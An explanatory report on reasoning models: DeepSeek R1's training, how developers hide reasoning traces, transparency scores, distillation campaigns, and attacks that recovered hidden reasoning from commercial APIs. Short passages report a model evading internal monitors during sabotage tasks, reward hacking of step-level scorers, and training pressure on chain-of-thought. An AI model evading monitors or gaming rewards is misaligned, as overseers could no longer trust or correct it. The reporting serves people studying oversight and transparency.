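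For a company that already had a comparable base model, however, the figure suggests that reasoning training would be a small added cost. DeepSeek's reasoning training cost about 5% as much as its base model, which is more than Ord's estimate of roughly 1%.

### What DeepSeek kept back, and what others could repeat

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, several smaller models trained on R1's outputs, and code for running the models, but not the full training code. It described the problem sets in some detail, with 26,000 questions in maths, 22,000 in science, 17,000 in programming and 15,000 in logic, but no one can rerun the training from a description alone. In its revised manuscript, DeepSeek announces a public release of the data but gives the placeholder "xxx" instead of an address. The journal's reviewers did receive a copy of the data.

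*Rate or Fate?* (2026) cites Hugging Face's Open R1 project as "a fully open reproduction of deepseek-r1" and dates it to the month the paper came out. Many other groups tried to rebuild parts of the recipe, but according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they still lacked critical details needed to match R1's performance and self-checking behavior. The survey also considers the best design for the algorithm and the rewards an open question. A published critique of the Nature article, presented in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, also objects to opaque training data and obstacles to reproduction.

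DeepSeek's general approach has held up better than its exact training recipe. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, quotes a researcher who considers it now "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning can produce very high performance. Others were already trying to extend the methods beyond maths and code.

DeepSeek's attempts to repeat the method on other models suggest that the base model matters a great deal. Early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 training steps, well below R1-Zero. A 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in maths did improve, reaching 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version. DeepSeek chose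 that model because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, before o1's release, so its pretraining data could not have included o1's outputs. All these results are DeepSeek's own, so they are weaker evidence than independent results would be.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

If the base model matters so much, perhaps it can already reason and reinforcement learning only makes it do so more reliably. Researchers test this by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does.

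Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on a single attempt (its pass@1). Its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (its pass@64) is then 96%. If training raises pass@1 to 90%, pass@64 rises only slightly, to nearly 100%. The trained model is far more useful, but the base model could already solve the problem given enough attempts and a way to recognise the right answer.

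Real models often show this pattern. According to Wen, Liu and Zheng (2025), DeepSeek's researchers first reported it after noticing it while developing GRPO. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) then studied it systematically and concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training went on. Six popular algorithms performed about equally well, and all fell far short of what the base model could do given enough attempts. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, could introduce new ways of reasoning.

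The formula for the advantage gives good reason to expect this. If a model never solves a problem, every answer in the group scores zero and training has nothing to reinforce. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, a group of 16 contains a correct answer less than 2% of the time. DeepSeek explains its success in a similar way, saying that pretraining on large amounts of maths and code allows the model to produce plausible candidates, and reinforcement learning picks out the good ones.

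But pass@k is an imperfect measure of ability. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one about 6% of the time in 64 attempts and about 64% of the time in 1,024. A high pass@k can therefore include lucky guesses from bad reasoning. Training can also reach hard problems indirectly, if skills learned on easier ones raise the model's success rate on the hard ones above zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that curriculum training, in which the order of the problems matters, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

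The evidence favours the view that training of R1-Zero's kind mostly brings out existing ability, but it doesn't establish a limit on what longer training or better-chosen problems could achieve. Whether training brings out ability or adds it matters less to competition between developers than it may seem, because customers pay for a correct answer on the first attempt. If it mostly brings out existing ability, the developers with the best base models had most of what they needed to build reasoning models before o1 appeared.

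### What follows about o1

Before R1, outsiders could only guess whether o1 had needed something more elaborate than rewards for correct answers. One candidate was a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek tried this but found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the scorer was open to reward hacking. It also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used. This technique explores many branches and uses a second network to estimate which are promising. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough estimator. DeepSeek said its failures did not prove that either approach was unworkable.

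R1 therefore showed that one fairly simple method is enough to reach roughly o1's level, but not that OpenAI had used that method. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, and the December version of o1 scored 79.2%. OpenAI also credited large-scale reinforcement learning, and the two models' traces look alike, which suggests that the methods were similar. But Tworek had spoken of a completely new optimization algorithm, and GRPO was already public when o1 came out. OpenAI may have used an algorithm similar to GRPO, or it may have made step-by-step rewards work where DeepSeek failed. Matching scores cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because different training methods can produce equally good results on the same exam.

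## What do developers keep secret, and what reasons do they give?

OpenAI could settle the question of how it trained o1 by publishing the method, but its descriptions of training have become vaguer since then. Its December 2024 system card named the kinds of data it had used. In the data and training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes the data only as "diverse datasets" that pass through a filtering pipeline. It also says that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes, which would have described o1 equally well. The section does not include the model's parameter count, its architecture, the amount of computation used or the tasks the model practised on.

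The table compares six developers of reasoning models. Dates in brackets mark entries that rest on an older model or assessment.

| Developer | What users see of the reasoning | What is public about the model and its training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary, which API customers must request | Broad description of data and method; number of chips for GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | Full traces at first; summaries of long ones from May 2025; raw text encrypted in the API by August 2026 | Broad description of data; architecture withheld |
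| Google DeepMind | Full traces at first; summaries from May 2025 | No basic facts about the model (December 2025) |
| xAI | Part of the trace (Grok 3, February 2025) | No basic facts about the model (December 2025) |
| DeepSeek | Full traces (R1, January 2025) | Weights, size, architecture, training method, and number of practice problems by subject |
| Moonshot AI | Full traces (Kimi k1.5, January 2025) | Paper on the training method, but no weights |

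The entries for Google and xAI come from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of AI companies. Google, xAI and OpenAI all scored no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The index counts Meta as an open-weight developer. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can read its size and architecture from the files, which do not contain the training data or the reinforcement-learning tasks.

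Anthropic discloses slightly more about its training data than OpenAI does. Its system card for Claude 4, quoted in বং-সময় সংবাদ's *ক্লড ওপাস 4 এবং ক্লড সনেট 4*, lists public internet data up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who agreed to its use, and data Anthropic generated itself. The list doesn't include quantities, so readers cannot tell how much of the training data came from each source.

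InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model to train on more than 100,000 graphics chips at the Stargate data centre in Texas. The number of chips isn't enough to estimate the total computation, which is that number multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the training run achieves, and the running time. DeepSeek published the type of chip and the hours for R1.

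Developers are more forthcoming about internal deployment, in which a company's own staff and systems use a model, often before release. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes encrypted copies of the weights, monitoring that can alert a human to stop a task, and alignment tests the model must pass before internal use. It does not say when staff started using Astra or how many agents they ran. Anthropic disclosed some less flattering facts in its August 2026 risk report: an unreleased model that it has no plans to ship, and 133 million exchanges with contractors that it had run without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

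### From full traces to summaries

Within days of launching o1 in September 2024, OpenAI emailed users who had tried to get at the model's raw reasoning, threatening to withdraw their access to o1.

When OpenAI launched o1, it gave API customers neither the trace nor a summary. Between November 2024 and February 2025, its competitors DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic launched models with visible traces. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, reports that users liked the visible traces and that those of DeepSeek's R1 in particular put pressure on Western developers to be more open.

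In May 2025, the month Google switched to summaries, Anthropic began using a smaller model to summarise Claude 4's longest reasoning traces, which it said were about 5% of the total. It still showed the rest in full.

That 5% matters more than it seems to, because a model usually writes long traces for harder problems. Also, if the longest 5% of traces were on average 20 times as long as the others, they would hold just over half of all the reasoning the model wrote.

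By August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all returning reasoning to API customers as encrypted blocks, according to a paper that Willison (2026) discusses in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. A customer's software can store a block and send it back with a later request, but the customer cannot read it. All three companies' policies were by then close to OpenAI's original one, which Anthropic and Google had at first rejected.

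### What a summary leaves out

When a second model summarizes a reasoning trace, it has to leave something out. False starts and repeated checks are obvious candidates, but someone looking for the cause of a wrong answer may need them.

The rewriting also hides how readable the original was. If a summariser turned one of R1-Zero's mixed-language traces into clean English, the reader wouldn't know that the original was hard to follow. Hard-to-read traces are already a problem for developers themselves. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI printed plain-language "translations" beside the traces from misbehaving agents in a recent report, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

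Researchers need the exact wording of a model's reasoning trace for some tests. In one, they reword the trace while keeping its apparent meaning and check whether the model's performance drops. If it does, the original wording was helping the model in a way that an ordinary reader could not see. Researchers can't run this test on a summary, because the summariser has already changed the wording.

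A summary can therefore mislead by misreporting the trace, or by accurately reporting a trace that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. In 2025, Asimov's Addendum found no tool for checking whether a summary matches its trace. A developer can compare the two, but its customers can't because they don't have the original trace.

### What the Transparency Index measures

Reasoning traces are a small part of what companies could disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, scores each company by how many of 100 indicators it satisfies. Each indicator is a question with notes on what counts as an adequate answer. Of the 100, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computation, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Only one, "intermediate tokens",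 deals directly with reasoning text.

The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and 30% agreed, down from 74% the year before. They compiled the information themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, with some help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, each scored 14. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses or publish their models' weights, raised the average considerably. They averaged 78, while the other ten companies averaged about 30. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were all in the middle group, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

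Scores averaged 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the assessment. The researchers rewrote the indicators, made several harder to satisfy, and added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. The nine companies that were also scored in 2024 averaged about 49 in 2025.

Even so, some companies became more secretive. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, Mistral's fell by 37 points and OpenAI's by 14, according to Stanford HAI. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, though its overall score that year was still among the highest.

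Training data and training compute were among the least disclosed subjects, along with how people use the models and how the models affect the economy. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise the model.

A company's total score on the Index doesn't show how much it discloses about a particular subject. DeepSeek published R1's weights and training method but scored 32, below the middle group's average of 36, because the Index also covers matters such as contractors' pay, user statistics and whistleblower protection. Someone who wants to reproduce a reasoning model would learn more from DeepSeek than from several companies ranked above it.

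### Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

Competition is a good reason for hiding raw traces from the public, since a rival can train on them, and for hiding architecture and reinforcement-learning tasks, which a rival could imitate. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, reports that OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2 Astra. But competition explains much less of what the Index found missing. Knowing how many people use a model in each country, or how many test questions appeared in its training data, would not help a competitor build one. A company may withhold the second figure because it could make its test scores less impressive. IBM's 95 points show that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but IBM is not competing for first place in capability, so its example may not persuade OpenAI.

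Security justifies secrecy about a narrower set of things. A thief who copied the weights of a model with Astra's hacking ability would have a dangerous tool. A parameter count is of little use to an attacker, because nobody can run a model from it. Monitoring methods are a harder case, because a precise account of their gaps could help someone get past them. OpenAI has found a workable compromise there by telling the public about a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. Its *Safety overview* (2026) admits that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

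Traces can also contain dangerous information that a model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman accept this as a legitimate reason to restrict access to traces. It better supports filtering them than withholding them all, because most requests have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, and developers already filter answers. Anthropic showed about 95% of traces in full in 2025, so it evidently considered the risk manageable for models at the time. More capable models may produce more dangerous traces, which would strengthen the case for restriction. Even so, the danger does not justify showing only a summary to a biosecurity specialist with a contract to test the model.

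One reason OpenAI gives for hiding reasoning traces is to keep them useful for monitoring. Hiding them from customers removes one reason to make them presentable, but other pressures can still shape them. Anthropic accidentally trained against the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In those episodes, the model's rewards or penalties could depend on what it had written in its trace. This was at least the second such incident at the company. Customers had no part in it, so hiding traces from them could not have prevented it.

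Outsiders also cannot verify that a developer has kept its hidden traces free from pressure. They must rely on the developer to find and report such mistakes, as Anthropic did when it discussed the problem in its August risk report, which Zvi (2026) reviews in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The argument for hiding traces from customers therefore also supports letting someone independent inspect how the company trains those traces.

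Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a score from 0 to 4 for the legibility of their models' reasoning traces, partly so that a decline would hurt the developer's reputation. A developer worried about its score might train the model to write more readable traces without making them more truthful. A legibility score therefore needs to come with tests of faithfulness, which Davies and Bearman also recommend.

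### What could qualified outsiders see?

None of the four reasons requires a developer to hide traces from everyone outside the company. An evaluator under contract is not training a rival model and can handle dangerous text under secure conditions. Davies and Bearman therefore limit their proposal to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers, and embedded evaluators who work inside a developer with some of the access its staff have.

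Several developers gave raw traces from internal models to METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, for a pilot assessment in early 2026. Google DeepMind says it may share raw traces when an evaluator's purpose justifies it. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and METR (2026) assessed the extent of the redactions in the public version and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. Readers of the public version could therefore learn whether someone who had seen the missing passages thought the omissions were fair.

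Developers are most reluctant to disclose architecture. In a statement quoted by Davies and Bearman, Anthropic says it would generally try to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that such information "presents a high risk of inadvertent leaks". In October 2026 it gave six METR employees roughly the access its own risk assessors have. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, model architecture remained off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead describes the restriction as a right to redact "certain model architecture details" from what METR publishes. The difference matters because an evaluator can use unpublished details in its assessment only if it has seen them.

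Anthropic's warning has some merit. Leaking thousands of traces requires copying files, which a company can block or detect. But a valuable idea about architecture may fit into a sentence, and an evaluator could still remember it after moving to a competitor. Companies have discussed having their own staff observe embedded evaluators and barring those evaluators from working at another laboratory at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A developer's own researchers know the same secrets and also change employers, so a few evaluators under such restrictions would add only modestly to the risk.

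Architecture can also determine how useful the traces are. If a model can do difficult reasoning without writing it down, an evaluator with every trace may still miss what it is doing. The evaluator needs to know whether the architecture allows such reasoning, and perhaps how much, but does not need the full design. Davies and Bearman therefore ask only for the relevant specifications, in a form that outsiders can validate for themselves. Validation is the difficult part, because a developer's assurance alone would reveal almost nothing about the design, but evaluators would have to take it on trust.

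## Does hiding the reasoning stop rivals from copying it?

Hiding reasoning traces has only partly protected developers from copying. DeepSeek showed that a developer can train a reasoning model without using another developer's traces. Competitors can also learn a good deal from the output that customers still see. In 2026, researchers recovered hidden reasoning from the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

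### How one model learns from another

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The simplest kind, which *Distilling reasoning models for efficient reasoning* calls hard distillation, needs only the teacher's text, so it works on a closed model. A developer sends the teacher many questions and saves the replies. The student then learns to predict those replies one token at a time, as it learned to predict ordinary text in pretraining.

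For a question x and a saved reply of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

L(θ) = − Σₜ ln p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

θ stands for the student's weights, and Σₜ adds up the terms for all T tokens. p_θ(…) is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the question and the teacher's text so far. A token the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore corrects the student most on the tokens it was least likely to produce itself.

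Suppose a teacher model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer. A student model trained on both learns from 3,300 tokens, instead of 300 if it sees only the answer. The reasoning tokens also show how the teacher reached the answer, including details such as which approach it tried first and where it detected a mistake. Without them, the student has to work out how to reach the answer itself.

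Reinforcement learning provides even less guidance. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out that a teacher's text gives the student feedback on every token, while a reward is a single number for the whole attempt. It cites Alibaba's report that, for its Qwen3 models, distilling a large model into small ones took roughly a tenth of the chip hours of reinforcement learning and produced better results. But Alibaba owned the teacher, so its students could learn from the teacher's internal scores for every possible token, which a copier lacks, as well as from the text.

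### What a full trace adds

DeepSeek ran the best-known comparison when it released R1. It trained six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples generated with its own models, with no reinforcement learning, according to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026). One of them started from the same 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model that DeepSeek had also put through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's paper gives these single-attempt scores:

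| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

So the small model improved more from training on a strong model's traces than from long reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek did not train a third copy on R1's answers alone, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the reasoning.

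In a smaller but more direct test, a team led by Zhang fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model on GPT-5.4 mini's replies to 10,000 prompts. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, the August 2026 paper that Willison discussed, reports that the model scored 68.4% on a set of 500 maths problems when it learned from answers alone and 76.0% when the training data also included reasoning. That reasoning was only an approximate reconstruction of what GPT-5.4 mini had written, so a student model may not need the exact words to benefit.

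OpenAI has since studied this question for hacking skills. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which the company published on 20 November 2026, describes training student models from the same pretrained model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. Some of the training data included the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The rest contained only what a customer would see: the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use.

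The student with exact traces usually did better after this first round of training, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. After additional reinforcement learning, it was ahead only at the largest amount of test-time compute OpenAI tried, and the other student did better with less compute. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports a slightly broader advantage, which persisted at "higher inference budgets".

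OpenAI concludes that protecting traces can limit the transfer of hacking ability. That is reasonable, since a serious attacker would probably pay for the larger amount of compute. The result is less reassuring for OpenAI about ordinary competitors, because a student model trained only on visible output could match or beat one that had the traces. OpenAI also produced the study itself and has a commercial interest in keeping its traces private.

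Copying a rival's model can even make the copier's own model worse. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, researchers trained several models on other models' replies to everyday chat prompts. The trained models mostly kept their scores on following instructions and on multiple-choice questions, but some became much worse at maths problems that require long reasoning. The chat prompts were unrelated to maths, so a developer that chose its prompts carefully might avoid the damage.

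### Who accuses whom

Accusations of copying began with DeepSeek's R1. Altman said DeepSeek had "inappropriately" distilled OpenAI's models to train it, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, also raised the matter in January 2025. DeepSeek later told the referees of its *Nature* article that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though it accepted that its base model had absorbed AI-written text from the web, as Gibney reported. Anyone copying o1 through normal use would have had only its answers and summaries of its reasoning.

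On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models and of using "obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of distillation attacks. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

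MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. DeepSeek, the company most often accused in public, made about 1% of them. Anthropic said it identified the companies from network addresses, request data and infrastructure, and in some cases from other firms that had seen the same actors. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

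Much of what these accounts collected was in Claude's visible answers, not its hidden reasoning. Anthropic says the aim was either to gather good answers for training or to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model, to score the work of a model in training. DeepSeek had said that tasks without checkable answers were an unsolved problem for its method, and having a capable model grade such work would help. Hiding Claude's reasoning would not prevent this, because the grade is part of the visible answer.

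Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in June. On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the companies had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

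Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added details about Moonshot. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which would look normal for a single customer. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had recovered full reasoning traces, which is a more serious charge than collecting answers.

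OpenAI made a similar allegation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The activity started at a low level on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests designed to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but did not know whether a single actor was behind all of it.

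These figures count attempted requests, which OpenAI said were "not necessarily successful", and it gave no success rate. Even if all 16,000 requests had worked, they would have produced a small fraction of the examples DeepSeek used to train R1. A small set can still be useful, since DeepSeek needed only thousands of readable traces for R1's first stage.

### Denials and defences of distillation

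Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. When American officials questioned their Chinese counterparts in Chengdu that month, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

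The Indian Express reported that Zuckerberg also defended the practice, calling it "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works", and warned that restrictions would put the United States at a disadvantage. Meta has released open-weight models, so this view suits its interests.

Nobody in the dispute considers distillation wrong in itself. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that leading developers use to make cheaper versions of their own models. It isn't illegal, as The Straits Times notes, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. The accusations are therefore about using fake accounts, breaking terms of service and recovering text that the developer had withheld. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has threatened sanctions for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that amount to theft.

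For the same report, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found companies and universities openly describing their use of American models. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. The line between ordinary use and organised collection is blurred, and Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where it falls.

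### Does Kimi K3 reason like Claude?

The paper on stolen traces is the only evidence here from neither an accuser nor the accused. Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk asked several open-weight models 90 questions. They also gave each model the first few words of a closed model's reasoning and let it continue.

After a short fragment from Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3's reasoning and visible answer shifted strongly towards Claude's style, and some answers were almost identical to Claude's. The Indian Express also reports striking similarities between Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude.

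Because two models did not respond, it is less likely that all capable models would behave this way. Training on Claude's traces would explain the result, but so would training on Claude-written text published by others, or an unusually strong tendency in K3 to continue in any style it is given. The researchers say their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

A negative result does not clear a developer either. The American agencies named DeepSeek too, and a model whose developer took mainly grades or practice tasks from Claude would be unlikely to sound like it. The campaign OpenAI described is also weak evidence about K3 in particular. It peaked in late July, when Moonshot was already answering questions about the model, so those requests probably came too late to have taught K3 much.

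### Hidden reasoning proved recoverable

The same researchers recovered the reasoning of closed models from all three leading American developers. They had no originals to compare with, so they could not prove that the recovered text was exact. On 120 programming problems, however, its length in most cases closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the developers had billed for. They estimated that recovering 10,000 traces would have cost about $720 at list prices.

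The researchers told the developers before publishing, and the developers changed their systems. OpenAI confirmed the flaws but said the operators of the July campaign had not broken its encryption or reached stored conversations. Anthropic said the researchers had not obtained its encryption keys.

These repairs were incomplete. In August, the security firm Xint found another way to recover OpenAI's hidden reasoning, and OpenAI did not fix it until 23 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Xint showed that the reasoning could be copied, but it didn't train a model on what it recovered or show that anyone else had used the flaw.

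In November OpenAI reported a test of its stronger protections. Six AI models played the attacker and adapted their attempts to the system's replies, according to OKdiario. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request worked 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its launch safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

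If the first pair of rates applied to single requests, 16,000 attempts would have yielded about 8,600 traces before the change and about 32 after it, which would make large-scale theft much harder. But this was OpenAI's own internal test, and its rates may not carry over to real campaigns. The test covered only the kinds of attack its attackers thought of, and in August Xint had found one that OpenAI's fixes that month did not cover. OpenAI also acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week for unauthorised distillation, so there is evidently still demand for its output.

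### How much time did secrecy buy?

DeepSeek opened its first reasoning model to the public 69 days after o1-preview and released R1 after 130 days. Hiding o1's traces cannot have delayed either release by more than that, and probably delayed it by much less, because DeepSeek would have needed time to train and test a model anyway. With R1-Zero, DeepSeek also showed that a model could learn to reason from rewards for correct answers instead of from another model's traces.

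Once R1's weights were public, anyone could download the model and generate as many reasoning traces as they could afford. Since then, hiding a closed model's reasoning has protected only what the developer's best model does better than the best open-weight model. Open-weight models trail by an average of three or four months, and that gap is still worth money to companies that lose the lead after seven weeks. The gap also matters for safety if the newest abilities include hacking, because a copy may not keep the original's safeguards.

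Sources disagree about how much of the narrow gap is due to copying. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered just as much. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the result depends partly on how many outputs a copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training. A company with few chips therefore cannot fully make up for that lack by copying outputs.

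ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, says it has chosen not to distil rivals' models, even if that means falling behind for a while. Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for the later stages of training its language models, explained why on 3 December, according to ITHome's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026). He called distillation the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months, but said that a large amount of distilled data improves a model so quickly that its developers can no longer tell whether their own pretraining was any good.

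Zhu also expects copied traces to lose value as models' reasoning becomes harder to read and moves out of text. He admitted that ByteDance was still clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic. That fits with distillation helping in the short run, though he also mentioned those companies' head start and greater resources.

### What tighter protection costs

In the blog post *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) argues that people who run AI agents need to see the reasoning they pay for, because a trace is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A user who sees it in time can stop the agent before it deletes something.

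Some of the new protections also limit ordinary work. If a customer edits an earlier message in a conversation with GPT-6.2 Astra, the API discards the reasoning that came after it. OpenAI's older models can no longer read the new models' reasoning. So a developer who corrects a mistake in a long task, or passes the task to a cheaper model, loses some of the reasoning they already paid for.

Encryption also created a privacy problem. The researchers examined 6,708 agent sessions that people had published online and found sensitive information in the hidden reasoning of 328 (4.9%). The sessions of real users contained 62 keys for accessing software services and 33 passwords. Some of this information appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Users couldn't read the encrypted blocks that contained it, so the only safe way to remove it was to delete those blocks.

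When the reasoning is hidden, researchers lose one way of checking whether a rival copied it. The test on Kimi K3 needed real fragments of Claude's reasoning, which the researchers had only because Anthropic's protection had failed. If the newer protections work, nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the test with its latest models unless the company supplies the traces.

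## What can outsiders work out about a closed model's method and size?

Outsiders who cannot read a closed model's reasoning can still see its answers, count the tokens they pay for and time its replies. Researchers have used these clues to infer how OpenAI's o3 reached its answers, how many weights closed models have and how much computation their training took. Comparisons between two models are usually more reliable than absolute estimates, which can be uncertain by a factor of 30.

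### What the ARC puzzles test

The computer scientist François Chollet created ARC-AGI-1, a set of 1,000 puzzles, to measure how well a person or a program handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets two guesses at applying the rule to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas about objects, shapes and symmetry. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* gives an earlier estimate that people score about 85% on average.

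ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, holds back 100 puzzles for a competition in which programs run on its own servers without internet access. A closed model can't take part, because it runs on its developer's servers and the developer would receive the puzzles. ARC Prize therefore tests closed models on another 100 unpublished puzzles, the semi-private set, but a developer could save these during a test and train later models on them.

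ARC Prize limited the cost of a run to $10,000 for its public leaderboard. Without a limit, a developer could raise its score by paying for more attempts.

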